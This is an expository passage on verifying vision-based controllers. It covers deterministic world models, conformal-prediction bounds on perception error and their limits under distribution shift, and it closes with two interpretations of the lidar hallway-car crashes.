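When nobody can describe the scene by hand, a second network can learn to generate images of it. In 2022 Katz, Corso and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, which takes the state plus a few random numbers, called latent variables, that vary the images. These numbers complicate verification because they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of them corresponds to real images. If the range is too narrow, the proof may miss images the camera could take, and if it is too wide, the reachable sets grow until they are useless.

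Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the random numbers. Their world model draws exactly one image of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. They train it to minimise

L = L_image + λ·L_control

where L_image measures how far the drawn pixels are from the real ones, L_control measures how far the controller's command on the drawn image is from its command on the real one, and λ sets the balance. The second term turned out to matter a great deal. On mountain car, leaving it out gave slightly more accurate images, but the average error in the commands rose from 0.018 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. A picture can look right and still lack the detail that the controller uses.

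One of their four tasks is braking behind a stopped vehicle, with images from the CARLA simulator. The car starts 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and has two seconds to get within 3.5 metres of the other vehicle without hitting it. The controller's command on a drawn image differed from its command on the real one by an average of 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a generative network with latent variables, the average difference was 0.12. The reachable sets were also five to six times smaller than that network's under the same verifier.

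Even then, the best method left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds of computing, although full braking would stop the car in less than three metres. The main cause was the image model and the controller rather than the motion equations. Across the four tasks, those two networks accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess size of the reachable sets on average, and for more when the tool started from larger boxes.

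In the first version of the paper, Geng and colleagues used statistics to extend the result from the world model to the system with the original camera. In the latest revision, they leave that step to future work and state that their certificates hold only for the loop containing the world model. They also expect the model to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

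### Bounding the perception error

It is also possible to leave the image out of the proof altogether. Many driving systems use the camera to estimate a few physical quantities, and a proof only needs to know how wrong these estimates can be. In the lateral example with u = −e, suppose the camera misjudges the offset by η metres. The command becomes −(e + η), and

e⁺ = 0.9e − 0.1η

One way to study such a loop is Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which works backward from the unsafe set to find every state from which the car could reach it, assuming the worst error within a fixed bound at every moment. With the lane edges 1 metre from the centre, a car that starts inside the lane stays there if the error never exceeds 0.5 metres. If the error can reach 1.2 metres, the car can leave the lane from any starting point, because a constant error of −1.2 metres draws it towards e = 1.2.

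The verification result therefore depends on the chosen error bound. Chakraborty and Bansal used Hamilton-Jacobi analysis in 2023 to find failures of vision-based controllers, but they picked the bound by hand. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues object that a hand-picked bound rules out a formal safety guarantee, and they derive the bound from recorded errors instead.

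The method, conformal prediction, is simple:

1. Run the system N times and note the largest perception error in each run.
2. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong.

With 999 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 950th smallest of the runs' largest errors. A new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its largest error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling the order of all the runs would not change the probabilities.

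The method scores whole runs, which matters because a bound that held in 95% of camera frames would hold throughout a 50-frame run only 8% of the time if the frames were independent.

Once the bound is known, an ordinary worst-case proof can use it to show how close to the centre the lateral loop settles. If the bound is 5 centimetres, the loop settles within 5 centimetres of the centre in at least 95% of runs. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the perception network, so the network can be any size.

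### Different bounds for different places

If perception is poor in only a few places, a single error bound for the whole drive is looser than necessary everywhere else. For example, if the error is at most 2 centimetres on a straight and 10 at a corner, the proof has to allow for 10 everywhere. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and compute a separate bound for each. The failure probabilities allowed for each region have to add up to the total allowed, so five regions might get 1% each to make 5%. An evolutionary search chooses the region boundaries, favouring tight bounds in regions that the car visits often and early.

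They tried this on a simulated version of the hallway car. A convolutional network and a filter use 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's position and heading relative to a reference path, and a simple rule then steers fully left or fully right. Of 4,000 five-second runs, they used 1,000 to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 as a test.

The best result, with nine regions, was a probability of at least 95% that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from every wall. The bounds held in 97.5% of the test runs. An earlier method, whose bounds vary with time instead of place, gave 20 centimetres. The one-centimetre gain is small for a computation of more than 200 hours, and 21 centimetres would fail the 30-centimetre requirement of the original hallway study, although that study used a different controller and different starting positions. On mountain car with blurred images,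 the reachable sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but took about five times as long to compute.

*Bridging Dimensions* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, approximates an image controller with small surrogate controllers that take the physical state as input, and verifies those. It then applies conformal prediction to recorded runs to bound the mismatch, either between the commands or between the resulting trajectories, and enlarges the reachable sets by that amount. This bound is the ε that a surrogate proof needs, but it holds only with a stated probability.

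### What 95% leaves open

Unlike a worst-case proof, a conformal bound covers only a share of runs and does not identify the runs it leaves out. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 4% of all trips, and perception fails on every one of them. A 95% guarantee can still be true, but it would be of little use to a commuter who drives west every evening and meets the failure far more often than one trip in 25.

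Under a 95% guarantee, a car that takes 20 corners a day could leave its computed sets once a day on average. It would not necessarily crash, since the sets may lie well clear of any wall, but the proof would no longer apply to that corner. The 95% is also an average over all the calibration runs that the team might have recorded. In the mountain-car experiments, the bounds held in 94.2% to 96.1% of the test runs.

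A higher probability requires more data. The formula needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound at the 95% level, and 999,999 runs for a failure chance of one in a million. A maker who has to collect that many runs on the road faces the same difficulty as one who tries to prove safety by mileage.

### When conditions shift

The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. If a team calibrates a lidar bound with all the reflective surfaces in a hallway covered, the guarantee doesn't apply once they are uncovered. If the team knows what share of trips will take place in new conditions, it can at least calculate the worst-case loss. Suppose a maker calibrates a camera bound only in dry weather, and 10% of later trips are in rain. In the worst case the bound fails on every wet trip, and the share of trips on which it is guaranteed to hold falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95%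 = 85.5%.

In the mountain-car experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the perception network on sharp images, then used blurred ones both to set the bounds and to check them. This shows that the method can handle a network working outside its training conditions, provided the calibration data come from the new conditions. The experiment didn't test what happens when the blur appears after the bounds are set.

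The guarantee from a worst-case proof can also fail under such changes, as the hallway crashes show. But the proof rests on physical conditions, such as a maximum error in the estimated position, that engineers can check with a second sensor while the car drives. They can check the numerical bound from conformal prediction the same way. It is much harder to check whether today's trip is exchangeable with last spring's recordings.

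### Two readings of the hallway crashes

On one reading, the hallway proofs were worthless for the real car. Someone choosing between two networks by their proofs would have picked the one that crashed in all ten uncovered runs over the one that crashed in two. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered hallway that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance, but their counts do not show this, because the networks without a proof did just as well there. The covered runs do support the weaker claim that the model was fairly accurate as long as few beams went missing.

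On the other reading, the proofs helped to locate the failure. They showed that, from every start in the band, the steering keeps the modelled car away from the walls if the lidar distances are correct. So when the car crashed, either the motion model or the sensor model had to be wrong, and the recorded scans suggested it was the sensor model. An engineer could have found the missing rays in those scans without a proof, but would not have known whether restoring them would be enough or whether the network also failed from some start that nobody had tried.

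Both readings are right about different uses of a proof. This one had no value as a certificate for the uncovered hallway, because its main assumption was false there, but it helped engineers narrow their search and work out what a repair had to achieve. It would be a mistake to issue the certificate without its conditions. The full statement is that the hallway car stays 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, in a corridor of these dimensions, if it moves as modelled and no surface reflects a beam away. A caretaker could have checked the last condition by walking down the corridor and looking for glass.
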